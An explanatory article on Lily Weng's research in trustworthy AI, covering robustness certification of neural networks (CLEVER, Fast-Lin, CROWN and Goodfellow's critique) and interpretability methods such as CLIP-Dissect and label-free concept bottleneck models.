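# Lily Weng's research program on robust and interpretable neural networks

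## What Weng means by trustworthy AI

Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng is a machine learning researcher at the University of California San Diego, where she leads the Trustworthy ML Lab. She studies two weaknesses of neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI. A small change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer, and people can rarely tell how a network arrives at its answers. Robustness research addresses the first weakness, and interpretability research addresses the second. Weng calls the field that includes both "trustworthy AI".

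Weng came to trustworthy AI from electrical engineering. Her faculty page at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, *Lily Weng*, lists a bachelor's (2011) and a master's (2013) from National Taiwan University and a doctorate from MIT (2020). The biography for her 2025 Stanford talk, *Toward Trustworthy AI*, adds a year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab before she joined UC San Diego, and internships at Google DeepMind, IBM Research and Mitsubishi Electric Research Lab.

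### Neurons, black boxes and adversarial examples

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as "stop sign", by way of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the previous layer's activations, and the last layer produces a score for every possible answer. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little until the network does well on a large set of examples.

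People call neural networks black boxes because a list of millions of weights, which anyone with the file can read, is almost no help in working out why the network labeled a particular photograph a stop sign. Weng uses the phrase in that sense. She told Bruch, in *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand*, that traditional models can be highly accurate and still offer no insight into how or why they decide.

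An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. A single neuron can show how this happens. A color photograph 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1 in this example. Suppose a neuron gives every number a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may shift each number by 0.01, which is too little for most people to notice. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the neuron's sum by about 0.04. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise the numbers with positive weights and lower the others, so that all the shifts add up and move the sum by 15. Real networks are more complicated, but deliberate changes also affect them more than random ones do, so a network that handles noisy pictures well may still be easy to fool.

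### From robustness to interpretability

On her homepage from just before she moved to San Diego, Weng wrote that she wanted to make AI "more robust, reliable, trustworthy and safer". The research listed there best fits "robust", since it covers enhancing, verifying and estimating the robustness of neural networks. None of the listed work concerns interpretability. Older entries are about robust statistics and hardware, including uncertainty quantification in silicon photonics. That usually means working out how small manufacturing errors change what a chip does, which is fairly close to the question she later asked about networks.

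It was still absent in 2021, when Weng, already on the San Diego faculty, gave a talk called *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks* to a local machine learning group. She complained that researchers had devised many attacks but few comprehensive measures of robustness, and in response she presented a series of methods from her own work. One, CLEVER, estimates how large a change a network can withstand. Others produce robustness certificates, which prove that no change to a given input within a stated size can alter the network's answer. The biography for the talk has the same four adjectives as the homepage.

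By February 2024, Weng's stated aims had grown from four to five. Her biography for *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024), a talk at the University of British Columbia, says she aims to make systems "more robust, reliable, explainable, trustworthy and safer". Her group had published its first well-known interpretability papers the year before, which may well be why "explainable" was added.

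Weng explained most fully how she sees the two subjects together that same winter, in *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024), an abstract for a talk at AAAI-24, a large AI conference. She called robust and interpretable machine learning "two vital components" of trustworthy deep learning and gave each half of the talk. She argued that robustness matters because people already use networks in self-driving cars, aircraft control and malware detection. Interpretability matters because researchers want to understand how networks work inside, and existing methods needed too much human labor, since people had to inspect neurons by hand or label large amounts of data for every new concept.

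The robustness half of that abstract starts with work from 2017 and continues past her doctorate. It includes a 2021 method for training robust networks up to 13.5 times faster than earlier training based on verification, and more recent work on agents that learn by trial and error and on conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers likely to contain the right one. The interpretability half covers CLIP-Dissect, a tool that describes neurons in words, and a way to build networks that decide through named concepts. Weng connects the two subjects once, near the end, where she mentions an evaluation of how robust some neuron-explaining techniques are. That evaluation concerns whether explanations withstand small changes, while the abstract's other robustness work concerns whether networks and their predictions do.

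Eighteen months later, the balance had shifted toward interpretability. In the abstract of her Stanford talk in July 2025, Weng listed three areas: automated tools for finding out what goes on inside networks, architectures that are interpretable from the start, and methods for evaluating explanations of neurons. These areas and all nine papers she cited concern interpretability. Robustness returned in a smaller role in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a talk Weng gave in Taiwan that December. The same abstract was used in March 2026 for Illinois Tech's *ECE Seminar Series*. In it, Weng lists those three areas first, with four references for each, and then says she will "also touch on" robustness verification, robust learning and jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. These additional topics have four references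 in total, compared with twelve for interpretability.

Talk abstracts are a crude measure because speakers tailor them to the host, and the Stanford talk had "interpretability" in its title. Weng's graduate course is probably a more reliable guide. The spring 2025 outline, the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *DSC291* (2025), has separate parts of about equal size on robust machine learning (attacks, verification, defense) and interpretable machine learning. The spring 2026 outline, the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *DSC291* (2026), differs only in adding a unit on evaluations to the interpretability part. Weng has shifted her emphasis toward interpretability without giving up robustness.

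### The Intel award and the NSF project

In 2024 Weng was one of eight researchers to receive Intel's Rising Star Faculty Award. UC San Diego Today's *UC San Diego Assistant Professor Recognized with Intel Rising Star Faculty Award* quotes a sentence from Intel's announcement that mentions only robustness and says she "pioneered the field of robust machine learning". That is generous, since research on adversarial examples was several years old when she took it up in 2017. The university's own summary covers both robustness and interpretability.

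Weng's comments in the same article show more clearly what she thinks the work is for. She named healthcare, transportation and criminal justice as fields with an urgent need for "transparent, equitable and reliable" AI. In medicine, she expects interpretable models to improve diagnostic tools and help professionals make better-informed decisions. In driving, she expects robustness and interpretability together to reduce accidents. She also promised work on finding and reducing bias, so that automated decisions would be fair regardless of race, gender or income. Neither robustness nor interpretability guarantees fairness, since a network can be unfair in a way that is stable and easy to see.

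The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports Weng's project "Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning: Interpretable Neural Network models with Robustness Guarantees" (award 2430539). In UC San Diego Today's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, Weng used nearly the same sentence about healthcare, transportation and criminal justice, but without the word "equitable". She again gave examples for medicine and driving but none for criminal justice.

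Most current explanations of a model's decision highlight the pixels or other input features that mattered to it. Weng's project starts from the objection that this highlighting gives no deeper understanding of how the model processes information. She plans to build an automated framework that explains a model's decision process in text, using concepts people already have, and to develop networks with this kind of interpretability built in. The article lists three objectives: more transparent decisions, easier debugging, and safer AI in high-stakes settings where people may need to step in quickly.

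Those objectives alone would suggest an interpretability project. The "Robustness Guarantees" in the title get little explanation beyond a remark that networks often struggle with small input changes. It is unclear whether the guarantee would be that the network's answer stays the same or that its explanation does. After a small change to a photograph, for example, a network might still answer "stop sign" while the concepts behind that answer switch from "red octagon" to "tree trunk". At least some of the money has gone to interpretability. Bruch lists the award among three NSF grants that supported an image classifier from Weng's group, which bases its decisions on named concepts.

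Weng also hopes that frameworks of this kind will lead to AI systems that are "transparent, controllable and aligned with human values". In AI safety, alignment means getting a system to act as people intend. Interpretability could plausibly help, because a developer who can see that a network relies on the wrong thing can try to correct it. But somebody still has to make the correction and decide whose values count. Weng did not discuss either in the article, and the phrase is better read as a hope for the field than as something the project sets out to test.

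### Two readings of "two vital components"

One possible reading of the claim that robustness and interpretability are components of trustworthy AI is that they are separate requirements, and a trustworthy system has to meet both. This makes sense only if a system can meet one and fail the other, which is possible. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust, because no change to the input can alter its output, but it is useless. A rule that rejects every loan applicant with an income below $50,000 is easy to understand, but a difference of one dollar can reverse the result.

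Alternatively, robustness and interpretability may each help achieve the other. A developer who learns that a network recognizes stop signs by their poles can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. An explanation that changes completely after an invisible change to a few pixels is of little use, so making a network more robust might also make its explanations more reliable.

The two readings require different evidence. Testing whether robustness and interpretability help each other takes experiments, because that is a claim about cause and effect. For example, one could train two networks that differ only in whether they decide through named concepts, and measure how large a change each can withstand. If the two properties are simply separate requirements, no such experiment is needed, but someone must still build a single network that has both. Separate papers on robust networks and interpretable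 ones would not be enough.

Most of Weng's writing fits the first reading, including the AAAI-24 abstract, with its two halves and two motives, and the course. The title of the NSF project fits the most demanding form of that reading, since it puts both properties in the same models. The second reading has less support, mostly for the idea that interpretability helps robustness. The NSF project's debugging objective assumes that people who understand a network can fix it. A workshop that Weng organized with her colleague Sanjoy Dasgupta in February 2026 aimed, among other things, to consider "how interpretability supports reliability, safety, and effective human oversight" (EnCORE, 2026). Resistance to small input changes would fall under reliability, but the organizers did not single it out. There is little support for the reverse idea, that robustness improves explanations, beyond the evaluation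 of neuron-explaining techniques in the AAAI-24 abstract. That evaluation tests explanations and need not show that a more robust network would have better ones. Weng does not claim in any of these texts that each property helps the other.

Weng also doesn't define "trustworthy" exactly. In her vision statement it is one of five adjectives, alongside "robust" and "explainable", while in her talk titles and the name of her lab it covers all five. The closest thing to a definition is in *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), the program of an ICLR workshop she organized with seven others. It describes trustworthy systems as "interpretable, robust, and aligned", and a few lines later lists the technical areas of trustworthiness as interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety. Neither list includes a threshold, so neither can be used to decide whether a given system is trustworthy.

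A center that UC San Diego launched in October 2026 has a stricter idea of trust. According to Fox, in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*, one of its principles is that trust requires verifiable evidence that systems perform reliably. Weng is one of four leaders of the center's initiative on independent testing of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. The principle is the center's and not specifically hers, but it helpfully shifts the question from what a system is like to what other people can check about it. A robustness certificate does well by that standard, at least for the narrow property it covers, because anyone with the skill can check the proof. A description of a neuron is harder to check because somebody first has to decide what would count as evidence that the words fit.

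## Proving that small input changes cannot alter a network's answer

Weng's early work centers on the size of the smallest adversarial change, which is the smallest change to a given input that makes a given network switch its answer. Researchers measure this size in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

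Finding this quantity exactly is rarely feasible. For networks built from ReLU neurons, a very common kind, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Reluplex, an exact method from 2017, can take hours on a network with 300 neurons. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that for ℓ1 changes no fast method can even guarantee an approximation within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

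Researchers bound the size of the smallest adversarial change from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because it finds a change that alters the network's answer, though a smaller one may exist. A robustness certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no change up to a certain size alters the answer. An estimate can be above or below the true value, so it guarantees neither bound.

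Weng and colleagues compared all of these on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The network had two layers of 20 neurons, small enough for Reluplex to handle. The table gives the average change per pixel needed to make the network read a digit as a different, randomly chosen one, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

| Method | What it provides | Average over 100 images |
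|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | certificate | 0.0309 |
| CLEVER | estimate of a lower bound | 0.0428 |
| Reluplex | exact value | 0.0777 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | upper bound | 0.0806 |

The attack came very close to the true value here, while the certified bound was too low by a factor of 2.5. Fast-Lin and CLEVER are both from Weng's group.

### How CLEVER estimates robustness

CLEVER came first. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the fact that a network picks the answer with the highest score. If f_c(x) is the score of the chosen answer c and f_j(x) is the score of some other answer j, the margin between them is

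g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

and j cannot overtake c until the margin falls to zero. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original input, and that it can fall by at most 10 per unit of change. Then no change smaller than 0.3 can use it up. More generally, the smallest change that lets j win is at least

g(x₀) / L

where x₀ is the original input and L is the steepest rate at which the margin can change anywhere within a distance R of x₀. (If the result is larger than R, the guarantee stops at R.)

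The rate comes from the gradient, the list of slopes that describe how quickly the margin changes as each pixel changes. If an attacker can shift every pixel by the same small amount, the rate at a given point is the sum of the slopes' absolute values, because the attacker chooses the direction of each shift to lower the margin. L is the largest such rate in the region. With the true L, the formula would be a proof. But a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, has 150,528 numbers, and nobody can search a region with that many dimensions for the largest rate.

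CLEVER estimates L by sampling:

1. Pick 1,024 random inputs within distance R of the original and calculate the rate at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 rates.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a curve called a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. It has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by that estimate.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst possible flood from yearly flood records. By one of its theorems, if the distribution of the maxima of large samples converges, it converges to one of three families. Only one of these, the reverse Weibull, has an upper limit, and L must be that limit. One runs the procedure for each possible wrong answer and keeps the smallest score.

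Sampling let Weng and colleagues run CLEVER on three full-size ImageNet networks, which no certificate of the time could handle. On ResNet-50, with random target answers, the average score was 0.30 in the ℓ2 norm and the best attack needed a change of 0.65, so the score was below the attack, as a lower bound should be. But on Inception-v3, the score was larger than a successful attack for up to 25% of images, depending on the target answer. Those scores were wrong as lower bounds, since a lower bound can't be larger than a change that alters the network's answer, although the paper describes the differences as fairly small.

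### Goodfellow's objection

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain and one of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples, objected within months. "An estimate of a bound is not a bound," he wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). The paper's main counterexample takes an ordinary, fragile network and adds a step before it that rounds each pixel value up to the nearest of 255 levels. This hardly changes the picture, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the graph of the rounding step is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so practically every slope that CLEVER samples is zero. The estimate of L is then zero too, and the network looks extremely robust.

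Strictly, CLEVER's theory excludes staircase functions because they jump. Goodfellow responded by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows and which random samples will almost always miss. Rounding inside the computer can similarly flatten slopes. Goodfellow worried most that a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

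Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which argued that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what is inside their own network. A designer who knows that the network rounds its input can calculate slopes as if the rounded picture were the original, a technique other researchers had developed for attacking such defenses. Weng's team tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using either coarser colors or JPEG compression as the rounding step. Neither raised the CLEVER score. For the easiest wrong answer, the score was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 with coarser colors and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

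This deals with the staircase only when somebody knows it is there, and Goodfellow had already allowed that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. The result is still an estimate rather than a bound, and later results from Weng's own group support Goodfellow on that point. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reported an average CLEVER score of 0.70 for a small MNIST network with no added staircase, although attacks on that network succeeded with an average ℓ2 change of 0.29. CLEVER may still be useful for roughly comparing networks, but a safety argument shouldn't rest on it.

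### Enclosing the network between straight lines

Weng and her co-authors had in fact begun to replace estimates with proofs by the time Goodfellow's paper appeared. Fast-Lin, from the same month, produces a certificate by arithmetic alone, with no sampling. It applies to ReLU networks, in which each neuron's fixed function is

relu(y) = max(0, y)

so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum passes through unchanged.

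A network with a single input number x shows the idea. Suppose the original input is 0, an attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin is

g(x) = 1.2 + relu(x) − relu(x + 0.5)

The answer is safe if g(x) stays above zero over that whole range. The simplest approach is to bound each term separately. The first relu is at least 0 and the second is at most 1.5, so the margin is at least 1.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.3. This bound is below zero, so it doesn't prove that the answer is safe. The calculation combines two values that can't occur at the same x, since the first relu is lowest only when x is zero or negative and the second is highest only when x is 1.

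Fast-Lin keeps x in the formula. If a neuron's sum y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then relu(y) lies between two parallel lines with slope s = u/(u − l):

s·y ≤ relu(y) ≤ s·(y − l)

For the first relu, the range is −1 to 1 and the slope is 0.5, so relu(x) ≥ 0.5x. For the second, the range is −0.5 to 1.5 and the slope is 0.75, so relu(x + 0.5) ≤ 0.75(x + 1). The first relu needs its lower line because the margin adds it, and the second needs its upper line because the margin subtracts it. Together they give

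g(x) ≥ 1.2 + 0.5x − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.45 − 0.25x

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0.2. This is above zero, so it certifies that the network's answer cannot change. The true minimum of the margin is 0.7, so the bound from the lines is still quite loose.

In a real network, Fast-Lin first computes the range of each sum in the first layer, which is easy because those sums depend directly on the pixels. These ranges determine the lines for that layer, the lines give the ranges for the next layer, and so on. A neuron whose sum is always positive or always negative needs no approximation. To bound the final margin, Fast-Lin works backward from the output, replacing each uncertain neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, until only a weighted sum of pixels remains. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the lowest value of this weighted sum is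 its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the result is positive, the certificate holds for ε. Fast-Lin then searches for the largest ε that works.

The calculation is fast. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues certified an average change of 0.031 per pixel in 0.16 seconds per image. A method based on linear programming, a standard optimization technique, reached 0.034 but took 21 seconds.

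CROWN, the next version, lets the two lines have different slopes. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) used this freedom in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to extend the method to neurons with curved functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, by enclosing each curve between suitable lines. They also used it for relu, choosing a lower line with slope 1 or 0, whichever leaves the smaller gap. This doesn't always help. In the example above, CROWN's rule picks slope 1 for the first relu and gives 0.2 again. But it did help on real networks. For a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons that classifies the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, the average certified change rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169 per pixel, while the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

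These sizes are tiny. An ordinary image file stores each color value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a certificate of 0.00169 covers less than half a step. For a typical image, it therefore rules out no altered version that the format can store. Attacks on the same network needed an average change of 0.0218, about 13 times the certified size. The smallest adversarial change lies between the two, and neither method can narrow the range.

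Certificates are more informative for networks trained to be robust. In adversarial training, developers attack a network during training and correct its mistakes, which may teach it to resist only those attacks. Using Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues certified an average change of 0.173 per pixel for an adversarially trained MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, against 0.022 for an ordinary one. Attacks on the ordinary network succeeded with changes of about 0.15. The adversarially trained network therefore provably withstood any attack using changes that were, on average, larger than those that fooled the ordinary network.

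### CNN-Cert, PROVEN and SingleProp

Fast-Lin and CROWN handled networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Most image networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, extended the line method to these networks, including common components such as pooling layers and residual blocks, and used the repeated weights to save time. On a four-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert certified changes of up to 0.0491 per pixel in 2.3 seconds, while a method based on linear programming certified changes of up to 0.0456 in 853 seconds.

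*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the same lines to bound the probability that random noise, rather than an attacker, changes the network's answer. Independent random shifts mostly cancel, so accepting a 0.01% chance of failure raised the certified size from 0.0316 to 0.0556 for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. An attacker would look for the cases in that 0.01%, so this guarantee suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

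*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) introduces a fast training method that makes networks easier to certify. It adds a penalty during training, based on an approximation of the linear bounds. A small convolutional network for MNIST trained this way averaged 94% accuracy on unchanged images and 81% verified accuracy for changes of up to 0.3. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network is both right and provably stable. A change of 0.3 is about ten times what Fast-Lin could certify for ordinary MNIST networks, so training a network for certification can matter far more than refining the proof.

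### Who was first

Weng brought CLEVER, Fast-Lin, CROWN, CNN-Cert and PROVEN together in her 2020 MIT thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks*. Huan Zhang contributed equally with Weng to CLEVER, Fast-Lin and CROWN, and Akhilan Boopathy was first author on CNN-Cert. Luca Daniel, Weng's adviser, co-authored all five papers, and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM co-authored all but Fast-Lin.

The thesis calls CLEVER "the first robustness score". In her AAAI-24 abstract, Weng goes further and credits her group with the first measure of robustness that doesn't depend on a particular attack, as well as "the first efficient robustness certification algorithms". Both claims need qualifying.

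*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, May 2017) had already given lower bounds for individual inputs that hold against any attack. The CLEVER paper acknowledges this and makes the narrower claim that CLEVER was the first such measure to work for any network and scale to ImageNet. That claim is reasonable, since the earlier bound for neural networks covered only one hidden layer, although that bound was proven and CLEVER's is not.

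The claim about certification is weaker, because Wong and Kolter (2017) published a certification method five months before Fast-Lin, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their derivation uses the theory of linear programming and is less simple than Fast-Lin's, but the Fast-Lin paper notes that with certain choices the two methods calculate each layer's bounds by the same procedure. A comparison table in the CROWN paper also marks both as scalable to networks with many layers. Fast-Lin was therefore among the first efficient certification methods, but it wasn't the first.

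Weng also describes CNN-Cert as the first efficient algorithm for certifying general convolutional networks. This claim is harder to settle because the CNN-Cert paper lists two earlier methods that could handle pooling and similar components. One, by Szegedy and colleagues, was fast but gave bounds generally too loose to be useful. The other, by Dvijotham and colleagues, gave useful bounds, but the paper leaves its efficiency undetermined because the method's code was not yet public.

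### Tighter bounds and larger networks

CROWN became the starting point for much stronger tools. Zhang's June 2021 slides, *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe two main improvements, and the small example above can illustrate both.

One way to tighten the bound is to search for the best slope, since CROWN's lower line for an uncertain relu may have any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0.75 for the first relu, the margin is at least 1.2 + 0.75x − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.45, because the two terms in x cancel. This bound is more than twice the 0.2 that either fixed rule gives.

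The other is to split the problem into cases, which is called branch and bound. If x is between 0 and 1, both relus pass their sums through unchanged, and the margin is exactly 0.7. If x is between −1 and 0, the first relu is zero, the second's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and its upper line gives a margin of at least 0.7. Together, the two cases prove that the true minimum is 0.7. A real network may have thousands of uncertain neurons, and each split can double the number of cases, so the method works only if each case is quick to check. β-CROWN, which Zhang developed with Shiqi Wang, Kaidi Xu and others, checks cases quickly by computing line bounds on graphics processors.

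Scale was still a serious limit in 2021. Zhang's group had software that could compute bounds for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, but according to Zhang, training methods based on such bounds were hard to scale to networks like ResNet-50. These methods also made networks noticeably less accurate on unaltered images. Verified accuracy reached 93% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3, but was below 10% on reduced ImageNet pictures with 1,000 possible answers.

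### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one input, one way of measuring change and one maximum size of change. Under a larger change, the network's answer may or may not stay the same. A certificate for one photograph does not extend to the next, so a car would need a new proof for every image from its camera.

How change is measured matters just as much. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left makes almost no difference to a person, but it can change many pixel values by far more than any certificate discussed here allows. The same is true of a rotated sign, a shadow or a sticker. Weng mentions later work on such changes, called "semantic perturbations", but each one needs its own mathematical description before anyone can prove anything about it.

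The proof applies to the network's original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the proof can show that it will make the same mistake under every small change. Verified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but measuring it requires labeled test images, and when a network is in use, its inputs are unlabeled.

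## Describing neurons in words and building models from named concepts

Weng's group has also studied how a network arrives at its answer, which a robustness certificate does not explain. Some of the group's methods describe the neurons of a trained network in words, and others build networks that make decisions using named concepts.

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that are interpretable by design from finished networks whose neurons are described afterward, based on what happens when someone changes the human-readable part. In a model that is interpretable by design, changing that part changes the output because it lies on the path from input to output, whereas rewriting a neuron's description in a finished network changes only the description. A built-in concept can still have a misleading name, and much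 of the group's later work deals with that problem.

### How CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron

Network Dissection (2017), an earlier automatic method, compared neurons with images in which people had marked concepts pixel by pixel, so it could find only the concepts they had marked. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the marked images with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts each image and each text into a list of numbers, all of the same length, and is trained to make the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well the image and text match.

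The method labels a neuron as follows:

1. Choose a probing dataset, which can be any collection of unlabeled images, and a list of candidate words, such as the 20,000 most common in English.
2. Use CLIP to calculate a matching score for every image with every word.
3. Show the images to the network and record the neuron's activation for each one.
4. For each word, calculate a similarity score, which is high if the word matches the images that activate the neuron.
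5. Label the neuron with the word that has the highest similarity score.

Suppose the results for four images look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Neuron's activation | "zebra" | "animal" | "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 9 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Tiger | 8 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Street | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

"Zebra" fits the first image best but fits the second badly. "Animal" and "striped" both fit the two images that activate the neuron. To choose between such words, Oikarinen and Weng use a similarity score based on

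log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word)

The first term is high if the word suits all the images that activate the neuron most. The second lowers the score of words that also suit the top images of many other neurons, as "animal" probably would, and the constant λ sets the size of this penalty. The version that worked best weights each image by how likely it is to belong to the top group, rather than treating it as strictly in or out.

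Nobody knows the right label for most neurons inside a network, but each neuron in the final layer stands for one class, so its right label is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng therefore tested their method on the 1,000 final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. With the class names as candidate labels and ImageNet photographs as the probing dataset, the method labeled 95% of the neurons exactly right, compared with 16% for cosine similarity, a simpler score. Accuracy fell to 46% when the probing dataset was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with no birds, although the method still labeled 22 of 59 bird neurons correctly.

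*CLIP-Dissect* reports that its method labeled the neurons of five ResNet-50 layers in under 4 minutes. MILAN, which writes captions for the images that activate a neuron most, took 55 minutes, and Network Dissection took more than 4 hours.

Neurons in the final layer are the easiest to describe because training pushes each one to respond to a single class. Two researchers checked 500 randomly chosen neurons by eye and judged the description a good match for 65.5% of them on average.

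### Neurons that respond to several things

Many hidden neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a single label can't cover. Oikarinen and Weng had listed this as a limitation of CLIP-Dissect, and two years later they measured how serious it was in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). They set the activation of each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's performance on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activate a neuron most, which are about all that CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31%.

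They proposed to describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that a concept is present in the image, which comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. A search adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would hardly improve the prediction. For one neuron, number 136 in a late layer, the sum begins

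2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

One neuron activates most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, perhaps because of sled dogs. Methods that look only at the images with the highest activations miss its weaker response to dog-like animals.

A weighted sum predicts a neuron's activation for every image, so researchers can compare its predictions with the real activations on new images. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess gets 0, the sums averaged 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.02. The sums are clearly better than single labels, but they still miss most of what these neurons do.

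### Building a model from named concepts

If existing neurons have unclear meanings, one can add new neurons and decide in advance what each should mean. A concept bottleneck model does this by first scoring named concepts, then predicting from those scores alone. When Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, people had to label the training images for every concept. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models without those labels in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023).

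The researchers asked GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates, and concepts too similar to a class name, since explaining a prediction with the class's own name would be circular. The final ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts.

Next comes the concept layer, which sits on top of an existing network (the backbone) and has one neuron per concept. Its training runs CLIP-Dissect in reverse. CLIP-Dissect keeps the neuron fixed and searches for the word with the highest similarity score, while Label-free CBM keeps the word fixed and adjusts the neuron's weights until the similarity score is as high as possible. Gradual adjustment needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, which CLIP-Dissect's best one doesn't, so the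 researchers designed another:

similarity = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

In this formula, q lists the neuron's activations for all training images and p lists CLIP's matching scores for the concept, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing every entry gives the most weight to images with extreme values. The method discards a concept if its neuron's similarity score stays below 0.45.

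The last layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of the concept scores, so a concept's contribution to the decision is exactly its score times its weight. The layer is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, and each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts.

On ImageNet, the model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network with an equally sparse last layer but no named concepts reached 74.4%, so sparsity accounts for about 1.7 of the 4.1 percentage points lost.

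People can correct the model by hand. It classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, and setting the score for "a hat" to zero corrected the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues also changed ten weights in the last layer, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images but made 17 correct ones wrong. They could not fix wrong concept scores in the same way, because the layers below the concept layer are still mostly a black box.

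### Information leakage

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model have names so that people can understand them, but the last layer uses only the concepts' numerical values. Those values can carry information that the names don't convey, which is called information leakage.

A tiny example shows how far this can go. Suppose the backbone produces two features, z₁ and z₂, and an ordinary classifier relies on 3z₁ + z₂. Now add a concept layer that mixes the features in an arbitrary way:

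s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂

The last layer can calculate 2s₁ + s₂, which equals 3z₁ + z₂. The new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, whether somebody names its concepts "striped" and "furry" or "loud" and "expensive".

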